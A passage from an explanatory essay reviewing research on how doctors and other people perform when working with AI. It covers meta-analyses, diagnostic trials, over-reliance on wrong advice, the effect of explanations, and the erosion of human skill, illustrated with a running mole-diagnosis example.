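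In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with AI that predated generative models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the people by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from this research in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

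A well-known medical trial from the same year found something similar. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The researchers suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test this. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* later examined chat logs from two trials. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others typed short questions as if using a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores, so the amount of information doctors gave the chatbot doesn't seem to explain the result.

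These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models and the ways of using them have changed, but the main finding has held up. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. That comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because even when a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by luck in a small experiment, and the team is compared with the higher score.

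Results were better when people and AI divided the work between them, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. They also checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

Newer medical trials offer more encouraging evidence that AI helps doctors, but no better evidence that doctors improve on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI were not shown to do better than the AI alone.

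*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives more detail on why this might happen. With help from a language model, 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who were wrong switched to the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and doctors who were right resisted its incorrect advice 65% of the time.

If the doctor in the mole example behaved like this, she would correctly judge about 116 of the 180 moles that only the program got right, and about 52 of the 80 that only she got right. She would judge about 887 moles correctly, compared with 800 on her own and 900 for the program alone. To beat the program while accepting its good advice at the same rate, she would have to resist just over 80% of its bad advice.

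### Following wrong advice

In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These results show that experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice. They don't measure how much harm such advice does in hospitals, because the researchers had made up the suggestions and real products are wrong much less often.

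Doctors can also rely too much on a program when it flags nothing. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service caught a median of 71% of one set of cancers without AI, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. Training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In another trial, all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

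People also rely on human experts this way. In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help doctors separate good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its advice. But *AI Consilium* cites a study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In the study of 46 doctors, adding a supporting citation made doctors accept correct advice more often (77% of the time, up from 34%) but resist wrong advice less often (35%, down from 92%).

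These findings are compatible if explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. Using the citation figures, the mole doctor would be right about 887 moles when the program's advice had citations and 855 when it didn't. But if the program were only as accurate as she is, citations would lower her total from 842 to 819. More persuasive advice helps people if its source is clearly more accurate than they are, but can hurt them otherwise.

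### Losing the ability to disagree

The doctor's opinion is useful only while she remains good at diagnosing moles. If her accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the chance that the program was right when they disagreed would rise from 69% to 79%. At 50% she would be guessing, and her disagreement would be no evidence against the program. Deferring often to the program could erode her skill and so help make deferring the best policy.

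The most direct medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI into colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Sánchez reports that in the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The doctors may have lost some skill or attention, but the patients may also have been different. A six-month comparison can't show whether the decline lasted.

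Experiments outside medicine can assign people to use AI at random, as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) did. Participants worked on 12 problems with or without AI, then on more without it. The AI group did better at first, but once the AI was removed, they solved fewer problems than the other group and gave up more often. Part of this gap may come from differences in who remained in each group. The researchers tried to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, but some in the AI group may have stayed in because the AI had answered for them. More people also dropped out of the group without AI.

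AI's effect on people's skills seems to depend on how they use it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice results but lowered their results when they later worked without it. A version designed to tutor them largely avoided this harm. The paper also cites research that found immediate benefits and no later loss of skill. According to the paper, the experiments so far don't establish lasting harm.

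Lange expects doctors who follow his view to keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. Kempt and Nagel expect little loss of skill if doctors always make the first diagnosis. Both expectations are plausible, but a doctor who looks for exceptions only when something seems odd may get little practice with ordinary moles.

A hospital that records only the joint results of doctors and AI could easily miss a decline in the doctors' own skills. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better while using AI than they did afterwards without it. For at least some patients, the hospital could ask doctors to record a diagnosis and their confidence in it before they see the program's score, and later compare these with the biopsy results. The hospital would then know whether the doctors' skills were declining,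 and each doctor would learn whether she is right 95% of the time when she feels 95% sure.
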